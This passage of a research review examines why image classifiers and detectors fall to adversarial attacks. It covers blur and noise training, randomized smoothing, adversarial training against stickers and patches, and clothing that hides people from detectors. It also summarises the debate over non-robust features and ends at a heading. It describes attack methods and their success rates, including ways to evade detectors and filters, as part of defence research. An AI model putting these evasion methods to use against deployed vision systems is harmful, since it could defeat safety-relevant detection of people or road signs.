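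The researchers measured errors on corrupted pictures and how often projected gradient descent succeeded when it could change each colour value by up to 2/255. They repeated both tests for several other kinds of training, including MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to each picture. All the networks below are ResNet-18s.

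| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Blur schedule | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Smoothing inside the network | 5.8% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| MixUp | 4.4% | 19.0% | 68.0% |
| RandAugment and blur schedule | 6.1% | 14.6% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |

The blur schedule removed more than a quarter of the errors on corrupted pictures but lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points. MixUp also reduced errors on corrupted pictures, yet made the attack succeed more often. Smoothing the network's internal signals early in training increased errors on corrupted pictures but reduced the number of successful attacks.

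In the last two rows, the network trained with RandAugment and the blur schedule made fewer errors on corrupted images than the adversarially trained network, but the attack succeeded against it more than twice as often. If attacks worked because networks handle corrupted images poorly, the attack should have succeeded less often against the network trained with RandAugment and blur. Adding the blur schedule to adversarial training did not help either, and the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time.

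The attack failed on nearly half the pictures even against the ordinary network, so it was probably mild, and a stronger attack might shrink the differences. The schedule's benefits depended on the network. With ConvNeXt, a more modern design, the error on corrupted pictures fell only from 17.0% to 16.4%. With ResNet-50 on a subset of ImageNet, it fell by 2.8 points, while the error on clean pictures rose by 5.0 points.

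The study also tested other training schedules, though not under attack. Mixing 20% blurred pictures into the whole of training, in no planned order, gave 18.0% errors on corrupted pictures, compared with 17.6% for the full schedule, so the staged order added little for this purpose. Training only on blurred pictures made the network misclassify 67.7% of sharp ones. A mismatch between training and test pictures can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, even when the test pictures are the cleaner ones, but these were ordinary errors that no attacker had to search for.

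### Voting over noisy copies

Noise can be a better defence if it is also added to the pictures the network receives after training. Rusak and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Cohen and colleagues that Gaussian noise can provide a guaranteed defence. In this method, called randomized smoothing, engineers first train a network on noisy pictures. Then, for each new picture, they make many copies with different random noise, have the network label each copy, and return the most common label.

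Suppose a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, with *p* above one half. No change to the original picture can alter the outcome of the vote if its length is less than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the distance formula of Ford and colleagues. *R* is the certified radius. (A fuller version of the formula uses the vote share of the runner-up too, and can give a larger radius.) With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that length moves each colour value by nearly 3/255.

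The reason is that an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, so many votes stay the same. The attacker's best case is a network with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 99% of the copies lie on the correct side of that boundary, the centre of the cloud is 2.33σ away from it, and the winning label keeps its majority until the centre crosses. With a boundary of any other shape, the label loses votes no faster.

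This is the earlier distance formula with 1 − *p* as the error rate in noise. Here, though, the distance is a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape, because it applies to the result of the vote rather than to the network's answer on a single picture. In practice, engineers estimate *p* from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but is not certain.

Randomized smoothing only partly supports the clean-training account. Training on noise matters because a network trained only on clean pictures will usually mislabel many noisy copies, and if *p* falls to one half, the radius is zero. But the guarantee comes from the vote, so the same noise-trained network has no guarantee when it classifies a single clean picture once. As with Shah and Raj's simulated peripheral vision, part of the protection comes from degrading the picture at test time.

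The guaranteed radius is also far too small to cover stickers, because it limits the total length of the change. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves a picture by √3, or about 1.73, which is three times the radius in the example. The stickers in the earlier example, which covered a tenth of a small picture, move it by about 8.8.

More votes would not close this gap. If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, an engineer could be 99.9% confident that *p* is above 0.9999, and the certified radius would be about 3.8σ. A radius of 8.8 would then require noise with σ = 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise much in images that noisy. A smoothed network might still read the stickered stop sign correctly, but the formula does not guarantee it, so someone would have to test the network against the stickers.

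## Does training on simulated attacks work better than training on noise?

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik ran this test in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They digitally added stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs from LISA, in Eykholt and colleagues' layout, and optimised the stickers' colours against each network. Under the longest attack, an ordinary network recognised 25% of the signs. A smoothed network, which was trained on images with Gaussian noise and classified each picture by a vote over noisy copies, recognised 62.5%. Noise therefore gave more protection than the formula guarantees, but the smoothed network still misclassified more than a third of the signs.

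The main alternative is adversarial training, which replaces the random noise with changes that an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage.

### An attack inside every training step

Training adjusts a network's weights, *θ*, to reduce its loss, *L*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Noise training reduces the average loss over random changes to each picture. Adversarial training reduces the loss from the worst change, so it solves two problems, one inside the other:

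minimise over *θ*: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here E is the average over training pictures *x* with labels *y*. The inner problem is the attacker's search for the most damaging change δ within the limit ε. The outer problem is the engineer's search for weights that keep the loss low anyway. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, one training step in the version that Wu and colleagues used goes like this:

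1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and calculate, for every colour value, which direction raises the loss.
2. Move each value by 2 in that direction, and pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there have been seven rounds.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.

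The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights. Running seven attack steps for every update makes training take about eight times as much computation, and the search may still miss the most damaging change to an image.

Training on simulated attacks can work better than training on random patterns, as the hypothetical stop sign with twelve patches shows. Random patterns would include a damaging one only about once in a thousand pictures, and less often as the network improved. A guided search may still find the few damaging patterns that remain.

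### Glasses and stickers

Wu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks against simulated physical attacks. In one test, the networks had to recognise the faces of ten people. The attack added optimised patterns to the frames of glasses, which covered 6.5% of each picture. Without an attack, the ordinary network was right 98.9% of the time. The most resistant adversarially trained network was right less than 40% of the time under strong attacks, and less than 70% of the time on unaltered faces. Smoothing had an accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

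The best adversarially trained network recognised 42.5% of the stickered stop signs, fewer than the smoothed network did. Against a square patch covering 5% of a face picture, adversarial training lowered accuracy from the ordinary network's 80.7% to 48.3%. So training on simulated attacks can be worse than training on noise, or than using no defence, if the simulated attacks are the wrong kind.

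Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Norm-bounded attacks, which can change every pixel slightly, might be so hard to resist that a network learns little from them, or they might be too unlike physical attacks, which change a small area a lot. The team favoured the second because the adversarially trained networks did much better than ordinary ones against the attacks they had trained on. When a norm-bounded attack could change each colour value by up to 8, the best adversarially trained sign network was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary one.

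This evidence is only suggestive. That network had trained on changes of up to 16, and its accuracy at that strength was only 54.0%, not so far above its 42.5% on stickered stop signs. Training on changes of up to 32 failed almost completely on signs. Difficulty probably contributed too.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

Glasses and stickers both cover part of an object, so Wu and colleagues designed a training attack that only covers part of the picture with one rectangle. To save time, the attack chooses the rectangle's position before its colours. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture and keeps the position that raises the loss most, then optimises the colours inside, where each value can change by up to half its range. For signs, the rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels in a picture of 32 by 32, or about 5% of the area. A faster version used the network's gradients to shortlist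 ten positions.

| Training | Accuracy on all signs, no attack | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Norm-bounded attacks | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Noise, with voting | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, shortlisted positions | 95.8% | 84% |

The sticker attack uses several small rectangles in fixed places, so the protection carried over to a layout the network had not trained on. It also carried over to triangles and hearts. But one face network, trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture, was right 81.2% of the time when a patch covered 20%, and 24.2% when it covered 25%. Rectangle training gave face networks essentially no protection against norm-bounded attacks, though it gave sign networks some.

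Wu and colleagues kept only the 16 sign types with the best pictures, partly to avoid extremely blurry ones. The ordinary network therefore learned from unusually clean data, as the clean-training account would suggest. But the rectangle-trained network learned from the same clean pictures, with sharp rectangles pasted on, and resisted the stickers without needing blur, glare or sensor noise.

These attacks were all digital, so Wu and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on resistance to real stickers.

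### Random patches as a control

The rectangles might have helped only because they covered part of the image. A network trained on many random stickers might also learn to ignore stickers, in which case clean training images would lack only ordinary variety. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. They trained copies of one small network on CIFAR-10 and on the German road-sign dataset, using 8-by-8-pixel patches in 32-by-32-pixel images. They kept the patches out of the centre so that they could not hide the object.

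One copy of the network trained on patches with random colours in random places. A second trained on patches of the same size, also in random places, but with colours optimised against the network as it learned. For a third, the optimisation also shifted each patch towards more damaging positions. The attack in the table optimises both colours and position.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error: no attack → attack | Road-sign error: no attack → attack |
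|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% → 100.0% | 2.7% → 98.8% |
| Random patches | 9.1% → 99.9% | 2.0% → 79.9% |
| Optimised colours, random position | 9.1% → 63.3% | 2.1% → 16.4% |
| Optimised colours and position | 8.8% → 45.1% | 2.7% → 10.6% |

Training on random patches made no real difference to error under attack on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by 19 percentage points on road signs. Optimising the patches' colours reduced error by a further 37 points on CIFAR-10 and 64 points on road signs. The second and third rows differ in little except whether the patches were chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. Variety alone therefore helped a little with signs, but most of the benefit came from training on patches optimised against the network. Adversarial training on patches also did not reduce accuracy on either dataset when there was no attack.

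Training on random patches looks more effective when the attack is weak. When Rao and colleagues let the attacker take only 10 steps on CIFAR-10, with patches in random places, the error was 96.9% for the ordinary network and 54.7% for the one trained on random patches. With 1,000 steps, the error of the network trained on random patches rose to 97.5%, so the training had slowed the attack without stopping it. The error of the adversarially trained network in the third row also rose, from 16.4% to 57.2%, so the advantage of adversarial training also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying.

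Training on patches that always appear in the same place can still leave a network vulnerable to patches elsewhere. Rao and colleagues trained another network on optimised patches in a fixed position. On road signs, its error was 85.6% when they attacked it with patches in random places, compared with 69.2% for the network trained on random patches. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on fixed-position patches had the lower error.

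Controls from other tasks mostly agree. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, trained the detector YOLOv5 with and without extra alterations, which included replacing parts of the picture with Gaussian noise. Patches optimised against each version made it miss 59.3% of objects with the alterations and 60.0% without them. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), where models only had to detect whether a picture contained a patch, adding random noise during training also did not help with unfamiliar patches. Even the position of a blank square can matter. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) examines a defence that covers parts of each picture with masks. It reports that training with randomly placed blank squares did not prepare the classifier for every pair of masks, and proposes searching for damaging positions instead.

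### Clothes that hide people from detectors

Most recent work on physical defences concerns detectors, often with people as the target. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared random and optimised patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people. It scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 88.5 with random patterns and 0.03 with optimised ones. The random patterns hardly affected the detector, which counts against the account's first prediction, that models should also fail under comparable random disturbance.

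The team then printed the patterns on cloth, made shirts and trousers, and filmed two people wearing them as they turned in front of a camera. Clothes designed against the ordinary detector hid the wearer from it in 96.1% of frames, but hid the wearer from a detector adversarially trained on norm-bounded attacks in only 5.5%. That detector was still vulnerable to clothes designed against it, which hid the wearer in 76.6% of frames.

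*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts patch training to detectors. It places patches at random inside the bounding boxes of about half the objects, divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes would affect the loss most. It then optimises the colours in those squares and adds a faint norm-bounded change to the whole picture. Each pass through the network updates both the attack and the weights, so the method needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

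They trained on COCO, which has about 118,000 pictures of 80 kinds of object, and tested on people. The attacks were a patch, a repeating clothing texture and a camouflage pattern, each optimised against the detector under test. The scores are average precision for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
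| Norm-bounded attacks | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | not given | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Neither clothing attack was part of the training, so PBCAT gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Training on patches alone did not protect against the clothing attacks or even against patches, although it had worked well for classifiers. The faint changes that Wu and colleagues had found to be of little use made a large difference here. When Li, Zhu and colleagues chose the squares at random, the scores fell to 59.0, 14.2 and 47.0, so searching for vulnerable places also helped.

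How much norm-bounded training helped depended on the detector. It lowered FCOS's score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9 and gave DN-DETR no protection against either clothing attack. PBCAT improved both detectors against all three attacks, though DN-DETR reached only 16.8 against the repeating texture.

Filtering the input can produce similar results without better training data. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put a filter in front of a Faster R-CNN trained only on norm-bounded attacks. The filter detects unusually strong patterns at several scales and blurs them. Even when the attacker knew about the filter, the detector scored 88.0 against the patch, 70.1 against the repeating texture and 54.6 against the camouflage. It scored 96.1 when there was no attack. These scores roughly match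 or exceed PBCAT's, although the two studies did not compare the methods directly.

The filter still depended on adversarial training. With an ordinary detector behind it, an attacker could lower the score to 58.8 by making the patch faint enough to escape the filter. With the adversarially trained detector, the best patch attack lowered it only to 88.0. A larger patch, printed across a T-shirt, lowered it to 62.0.

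### Why a fixed collection of attacks is not enough

Adding pictures of attacks to the training set once did little to stop new attacks in an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of such pictures. They optimised 50 patches against YOLOv5, pasted them onto training pictures and trained the detector on an equal mixture of patched and clean pictures. Before this training, the patches made the detector miss 62.1% of objects. Afterwards, the same patches made it miss 16.2%, but new patches optimised against the retrained detector made it miss 58.8%.

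Patches of random noise also became much less harmful, with the share of missed objects falling from 52.5% to 17.8%. The retrained detector could therefore cope with random patches and still fail against optimised ones. The two low figures should be treated with some caution, because the same detector missed about 39% of objects in ordinary pictures without patches. The patched test pictures may have been easier, or the detector may have trained on some of them. These doubts do not affect the finding that the detector improved only slightly against new patches.

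*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) studies driving models that combine images from several cameras into a view from above. Adversarial camouflage on vehicles cut one model's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, and further training on 500 camouflaged examples restored it to 0.615. This training would provide lasting protection only if the score stayed high against new camouflage designed to fool the retrained model.

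These experiments still give considerable support to a data-based explanation. Rao and colleagues changed only the network's training data, and its accuracy on attacked road signs rose from about 1% to 89%. The type of attack in the training data also mattered, since norm-bounded training failed against glasses and training with patches in a fixed position failed when the patches were moved.

But the examples that helped most were patches optimised against the network's current weights, and the most helpful patches change whenever the weights do. A camera could record glare and rain for years without producing one. The network had not trained on these patches, so their absence is a gap in the data in a broad sense, but that gives engineers no reason to expect noisier images to fill it. When Rao and colleagues trained a network on random patches instead, the attack still succeeded on about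 four road signs in five.

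## Do attacks exploit what the training data lack or what they contain?

One explanation for why attacks work is that they push a picture into regions where the network had no training examples. Another is that they use patterns the network learned from its examples and that help it recognise objects. Missing data alone cannot explain why an attack works, because ordinary training pictures contain neither random patches nor optimised ones, yet only training on the optimised ones helped Rao and colleagues' networks much.

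### Leaving the surface of natural images

A small picture whose 3,072 colour values are picked at random looks like static. Researchers often assume that the few pictures that look like photographs lie on a thin surface, the natural image manifold. Changes that a camera could record, such as a different angle of a stop sign, keep a picture on this surface, but adding a speckle tuned to one network moves it off, to a picture that no camera would take. All the training examples lie on the surface, so the network may behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere.

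This is the most general testable form of the clean-training account. Sensor noise, glare and stickers all move a picture away from the surface of clean photographs. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly compares the network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs wherever the tests did not cover. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is a more specific version. The boundary separates the classes on the surface but also extends beyond it, where it can lie very close to the surface.

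The idea is hard to check on natural photographs because nobody can write down the surface they lie on. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by making a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Each picture corresponds to a letter, a font and six numbers for the transformation, so the surface is known exactly.

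They first ran ordinary attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. For each attacked picture, they searched for the closest picture on the surface with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved it straight off the surface. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface around each picture from its 50 nearest neighbours.

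They then built attacks that stay on the surface. An encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers, the attack looks for a small change to those numbers that raises the network's loss, and a decoder turns the new numbers back into a picture. For the letters, the attack looks for a tilt or stretch that makes the network misclassify the letter. For handwriting, clothes and faces, the team trained a separate generative network on each class to do the encoding and decoding. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones. One removed the tail of a handwritten "8" and another removed the collar of a pullover.

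Networks therefore also misclassify images on the surface, which is the main objection to the off-manifold explanation. This result is more reliable for the letters, where the surface did not have to be approximated. The generative networks used in the other cases sometimes produced images off the true surface, such as a misshapen "A", and the faces they generated were often unrealistic. Training one generator per class was meant to keep the true label unchanged, but a strongly altered "5" can start to look like a "6", and a network that then answers "6" has arguably made no mistake.

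The objection is also narrower than it seems. Stutz and colleagues trained their networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, on-surface attacks succeeded less often, roughly in step with ordinary test error, and they concluded that these attacks just find ordinary mistakes. The success rate of the usual off-surface attacks hardly changed. Both results are compatible with the off-manifold explanation, since more pictures from the surface would not supply examples away from it.

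### Almost every direction leads off the surface

Random noise also leaves the surface, which is a bigger problem for the explanation. The letter pictures have 784 pixels, but only six numbers can vary once the letter and font are fixed. A random change to the pixels would therefore be almost perpendicular to the surface, with over 99% of its length pointing off it. With 50 neighbours defining the surface, the figure would still be about 97%. So the measurements show that ordinary attacks do not follow the surface, but not how attacks differ from noise.

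In Ford and colleagues' example of a single CIFAR-10 picture, the network classified nearly all the noisy copies correctly, although they were more than 20 times as far from the original as the successful attack. If having no training examples of such images were enough to make the network behave arbitrarily, it should have failed on the noisy copies as well.

The same pattern appears in newer vision-language models, where *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks push a picture's internal representation in directions rarely seen in clean pictures. This may help engineers detect attacks, but it does not explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

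Attacks also transfer between networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a picture optimised against one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. If each network behaved arbitrarily away from its training data, we would have little reason to expect them to agree.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks agree because they learned the same patterns from similar data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

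E [ min over allowed δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ]

is also above zero, so that it still tends to agree after an attacker has done their worst. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not under attack.

Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 and match the label in 95% of pictures. Both have a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If an attacker can shift the first by only 0.2 but the second by 3, the first feature's usefulness falls to 0.7 under attack, while the second's falls to −2.1, so it indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training measures only how well a feature works on unattacked pictures, so it doesn't favor the first feature over the second.

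To test whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on pictures with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target class. The perturbation's length is at most 0.5, or about 2 levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly.
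4. Label the perturbed picture with the target class. Under the fixed rule, every dog is now labelled "frog", though it still looks like a dog.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on nine animal groups from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
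| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the animals.

The fixed rule gives the clearest evidence. A network that learned only from visible shapes would have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero on the ordinary test. The new network recognised real frogs, so it must have learned something about them from the perturbations on pictures of dogs. If those perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned patterns that real frogs do not have.

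In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training data. They took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it matched that of a chosen training picture. The new picture had the features that the robust network used in the training picture, and little else that predicted the label. As a control, they built another set in the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, with no attacks added.

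| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training pictures made the network far harder to attack, which supports an explanation based on data. But the strong version of the clean-training account attributes the vulnerability to disturbances missing from the training pictures, and this improvement came from removing information from them. Attacks still contributed indirectly, because the robust network used to select the features had been trained on attacks.

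### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the relabelling result with their own code. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about what the result means.

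*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that a small perturbation can also carry a faint version of a robust feature. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the pictures with random wrong labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. After training on the pictures with fixed wrong labels, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% obtained with fixed labels is therefore better evidence that classifiers can learn from fragile patterns.

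Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a feature could combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Under the definition, this feature would count as useful and non-robust, although an attack would change only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such perturbations could not have taught the new network to recognise real pictures.

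In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that carry no useful signal. His method looks for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right answer. With a limit of 8/255, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A network trained on standard attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while one trained on his attacks reached only 2.5% because it had learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

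Nakkiran also found a case where the data seem to contain no fragile features. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with random noise on every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple rule can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This result is hard to explain by clean training, because every training picture was noisy and the network still became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

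In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that fixing a network's quirks would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because standard attacks also exploit patterns worth learning. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They added that Nakkiran's attacks strengthen the evidence for a link between useful features and transfer, since those attacks neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. In their own experiments, network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were easier to fool with attacks made for the first network.

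Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as a model's ordinary mistakes or its guesses about unrelated pictures. The new network might therefore learn from the relabelled pictures by copying the old one. This description is fair, but copying helps the new network on real pictures only if the old network responded to something that real pictures contain.

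Recent work supports a mixed view. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling experiment to medical images and concludes that fragile but useful patterns are common there too. To a specialist, the altered set would look like the original images with wrong labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory overlooks attacks that do not directly use such patterns, and treats these "adversarial bugs" as a separate category. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) presents interference inside the network as a further cause that complements explanations based on data.

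### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar combinations

The two explanations can be reconciled. A picture of a dog with a faint frog pattern added lies off the surface of natural images, because dogs don't have frog patterns, so the training data lack such pictures. But the data do contain the pattern itself, in real pictures of frogs, and the network learned it from them.

The lidar attacks had the same structure, because they placed the sparse cluster of points that a partly hidden car normally produces where nothing blocked the sensor's view. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) makes the related point that models of 3D point clouds often rely on point density or viewpoint, although neither changes the object's shape. Recordings from real sensors can therefore contain fragile cues as well as useful variety.

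This would also explain why adversarial training works better than collecting more pictures. In adversarial training, the network trains on a dog with a frog pattern and the label "dog", so the pattern stops being a reliable sign of frogs. Ordinary pictures, clean or noisy, reinforce the link between the pattern and the label "frog".

Some attacks don't fit this description. Nakkiran's attacks seem to work without a familiar pattern, and the attacks on computer-drawn letters may too, because plain letters on a constant background leave little room for hidden cues.

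### What this means for visible patches

The relabelling experiment used changes too small for people to notice, so it is only indirect evidence about stickers. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes the attacker may make. For example, a gun-like texture may be robust to small digital changes but not to physical ones, because no faint speckle would disrupt it but an attacker could easily print it on a turtle.

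The physical experiments give some support to this idea. Most of the turtle's wrong labels were gun-related, which suggests that the network had learned the pattern from real guns. DiffSign's pictures fooled commercial systems that Ma and colleagues could not inspect, as expected if those systems rely on features that many detectors share. People may recognise some of these features too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

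*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that fragile features respond to small patterns that usually occur with larger ones people can interpret, which could link faint attacks to visible ones. It also reports that attacks made against robust networks transfer better than those made against ordinary networks.

Other results suggest that patches also exploit quirks of individual networks. In outdoor tests, Eykholt and colleagues' poster worked much less well on a second detector, and most of the hiding attacks failed on commercial cars. Differences in how the detectors work could explain part of this, so a patch that transfers poorly may still contain useful signal.

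The off-manifold explanation has the same problem with patches as with faint attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues defeated a detector with optimised patterns on clothing, but random patterns, which are also unlike the training data, hardly affected it.

A patch version of the relabelling experiment would be more direct. Researchers could add patches to pictures of dogs so that a network classifies them as frogs, label the pictures "frog", and test whether a new network trained on them recognises real frogs. The results would be harder to interpret than those of the original experiment, because a large patch can contain a visible piece of a frog.

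### Could degraded training suppress fragile patterns?

Ilyas and colleagues expect added noise to disrupt fragile features more than robust ones, and so to make a network rely less on the fragile ones. Training on degraded pictures could then help a network resist attacks without preparing it for degraded pictures. This would fit the finding by Lu, Thorat and colleagues that a simulated childhood improved resistance to small attacks on sharp pictures. It would also give the moderate version of the clean-training account a different mechanism, in which sharp, clean pictures make a network vulnerable because they preserve faint patterns that it can learn to use.

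Weak noise may not hide the patterns a network uses. At σ = 0.1, noise typically moves a picture only about 0.1 along any one direction, while the perturbations in the relabelling experiment were up to 0.5 long. If the natural patterns they imitate are about as strong, a network could still detect those patterns. Hiding them would take noise of around σ = 0.5, which shifts a typical colour value by half its range. This may be one reason Ford and colleagues' noise training helped only moderately.

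Training on blurred pictures does not teach a network to ignore fine patterns in sharp ones, even when the blur erases those patterns completely. The blur schedule tested on CIFAR-10 also ended mostly on sharp pictures, which gave the network time to learn fine patterns. This may be why the schedule did so little against attacks.

Suppressing these patterns can also lower accuracy, because they help the network classify ordinary pictures. Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' network from 95.3% to 90.8%. The network trained on robust features lost more accuracy, but one trained on the control set lost nearly as much, so most of that loss probably came from how the team built the pictures.

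Researchers could test this mechanism by repeating the relabelling experiment with a network trained on degraded pictures. If that network relies less on fragile patterns, a new network trained on attacks against it should learn less about real objects. If the new network learns just as much, training on degraded pictures must help in some other way.

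## Is high-dimensional geometry the cause?

Some explanations attribute attacks to fragile patterns that a network has learned, while others attribute them to the number of values in a picture. A small colour picture contains 3,072 values and a large one more than 100,000, and spaces with that many dimensions behave in ways that are hard to imagine. If the number of values alone made attacks possible, networks would be vulnerable whether they trained on clean pictures or noisy ones, because adding noise doesn't change that number.

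### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the simplest version of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It chooses one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. To raise the score, an attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one. If each of *n* values changes by ε, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

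Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Moving one colour value by one level out of 255 changes the score by about 0.0002. Moving all 3,072 values by one level, each in the direction that helps the attack, changes it by 0.60. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.011. The attack's effect is larger than the noise's by a factor of √*n*, where *n* is the number of colour values. This factor is about 55 for this picture and 388 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Ford and colleagues' distance formula describes the same gap.

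Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build nonlinear neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. To test this, they used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear. On MNIST, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

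The argument also implies that training on random noise should help little, because random changes would mostly cancel and leave a noisy picture hardly more difficult than a clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with a random step up or down at every pixel and another with random changes of varying size. Under attack, they misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits, so noise training made almost no difference. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

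### The score grows too

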